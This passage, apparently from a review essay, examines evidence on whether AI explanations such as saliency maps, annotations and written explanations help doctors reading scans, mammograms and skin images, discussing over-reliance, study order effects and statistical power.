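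Gaube and colleagues found that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. According to Yesil, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct annotated advice as with no AI. Part of that gain must come from the advice rather than the annotations, because the comparison is with unaided reading.

It is also unclear whether this is evidence about saliency maps. Gaube and colleagues call the annotations explainable AI, but neither they, in their summary, nor Yesil says that a saliency method produced them. A segmentation network or a person could equally have drawn them. An outline around a small bleed makes the advice easy to verify, as Fok and Weld recommend, whether or not the outline reflects how the AI reached its answer. A coarse Grad-CAM patch over the same part of the brain would leave a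 much larger area to search. Until the source of the annotations is clear, the study supports marking the suspected abnormality, but not showing what a classifier used.

Other evidence suggests that under-reliance is common. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. A saliency map could in principle help with the second mistake by showing radiologists that the AI had relied on a shadow they had already noticed, but none of these studies tested that use.

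### Explanations in medical terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier trained on images that dermatologists annotated with the characteristics that distinguish melanomas from moles. The classifier named the characteristic it detected with the most confidence and marked the region containing it.

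Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight moles, first with the classifier's answer and then with the explanation as well. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each of the 16 images counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was slightly less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

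As in the mammography study, the dermatologists always saw the explained version second, with the same images. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a second look can help even someone who doesn't remember the first, for example because they have practised the task.

Some of the gain could also come from dermatologists following the classifier more often. Among the 753 diagnoses in the eye-movement analysis, they disagreed with the classifier 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. Agreeing with it more often would tend to raise their scores, because its balanced accuracy on the collection that supplied the study's images was 86.5%, higher than theirs even with explanations.

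The explanations took effort to use. Dermatologists' eyes stopped at more places with an explanation than without one, on average 16.7 versus 14.2 when they agreed with the classifier and 22.7 versus 19.6 when they disagreed. Some of the extra stops must be on the explanation itself, so the increase does not show that the dermatologists examined the mole more carefully. In the CT study also, correct annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading time compared with no AI.

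*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser et al., 2024) compared written explanations with saliency maps. Eighty-five healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with an AI's advice and one or both kinds of explanation. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding saliency maps reduced it. This agrees with the results for lay people in the study of moles. Fluent text may read as a finished argument, and adding a map may help because readers can check the text against it. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, the reader has reason to doubt the advice.

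### What the wider literature reports

Of the 51 medical imaging studies in a 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues, only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect doctors from an AI's mistakes, for example by including cases with deliberately incorrect AI output.

| Outcome tested explicitly | Studies | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 |
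| Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Safety from wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The remaining studies in each row had mixed results or found no effect. Both positive safety results came from systems designed to discourage automatic agreement. One deliberately made accepting advice take more effort. The other showed contrasting explanations, much as Bansal and colleagues' pilot study did by highlighting words for both answers. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong classifications. In the other, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy.

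Six studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but their results differ sharply from those in the other rows. An explanation that raises trust in every answer also raises trust in the wrong ones, so this danger would look like a success in a study that measures only trust.

The review's count of 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions probably overstates how much explanations help. It includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review counts the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but 5.2 of the 6 points came from the prediction.

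Ratings can mislead here, as they did in the experiments with lay people. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of explanation, and what they understood often differed from what they thought they had understood.

Only one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias took place during live patient care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so they neither benefited from its correct predictions nor were misled by its wrong ones. Unlike participants in most reader studies, they could examine and question the patient, and the predictions may have added little to what they already knew.

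### Why the results conflict

Only some of these studies compare an explanation with the AI's answer alone, which is the comparison that shows what the explanation adds.

| Study | Explanation | Order of conditions | Added to the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Grad-CAM | Separate random groups | No significant change |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Grad-CAM | Separate random groups | No significant change |
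| Neurosurgeons in the review | SmoothGrad | Explanation last | No significant change |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Explanation last | Followed altered advice half as often |
| Chanda and colleagues | Named features with regions | Explanation last | 2.8 points of accuracy |
| Gaube and colleagues | Annotations of unclear origin | Random | Less under-reliance |

In this group, saliency maps clearly helped only where they came last and the researchers had altered the AI's advice. The neurosurgeons also saw the maps last but gained almost nothing from them, so showing maps last doesn't guarantee a benefit. The altered advice may matter more, because when researchers change a correct rating, the image and the map may still support the original one. In the study of moles, by contrast, the classifier made its own mistakes, and a heatmap over a benign mole looks much the same whether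 the classifier has called it a mole or a melanoma.

The heatmap on the misidentified bee-eater had the same weakness, and so would a map of any medical image with one obvious lesion. In a mammogram or head scan, however, finding the abnormality is a large part of the task, so a map or outline can help by pointing to something the doctor overlooked. This could explain why the better results come from mammograms and head scans, though no study has varied the task while keeping the explanation the same.

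Differences in the AI's error rate would also produce different results. The rate was 17% for the lay people, about 20% for the physicians and for the head scans, and 30% for the mammograms. People who see frequent errors may start to look for them, and a map gives them somewhere to look. A hospital's system would normally be wrong much less often, so its users would have less practice at catching mistakes and less reason to look for them.

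Many of the null results are also compatible with a modest benefit. Suppose heatmaps reduced the rate at which people follow wrong advice from 36% to 30%. A study would need about 960 readings of wrongly classified images in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual significance level, even if all readings were independent. With two such images per person, that means 480 people per group. Xu and colleagues had about 156 lay people in each of their four groups, and fewer than 40 physicians.
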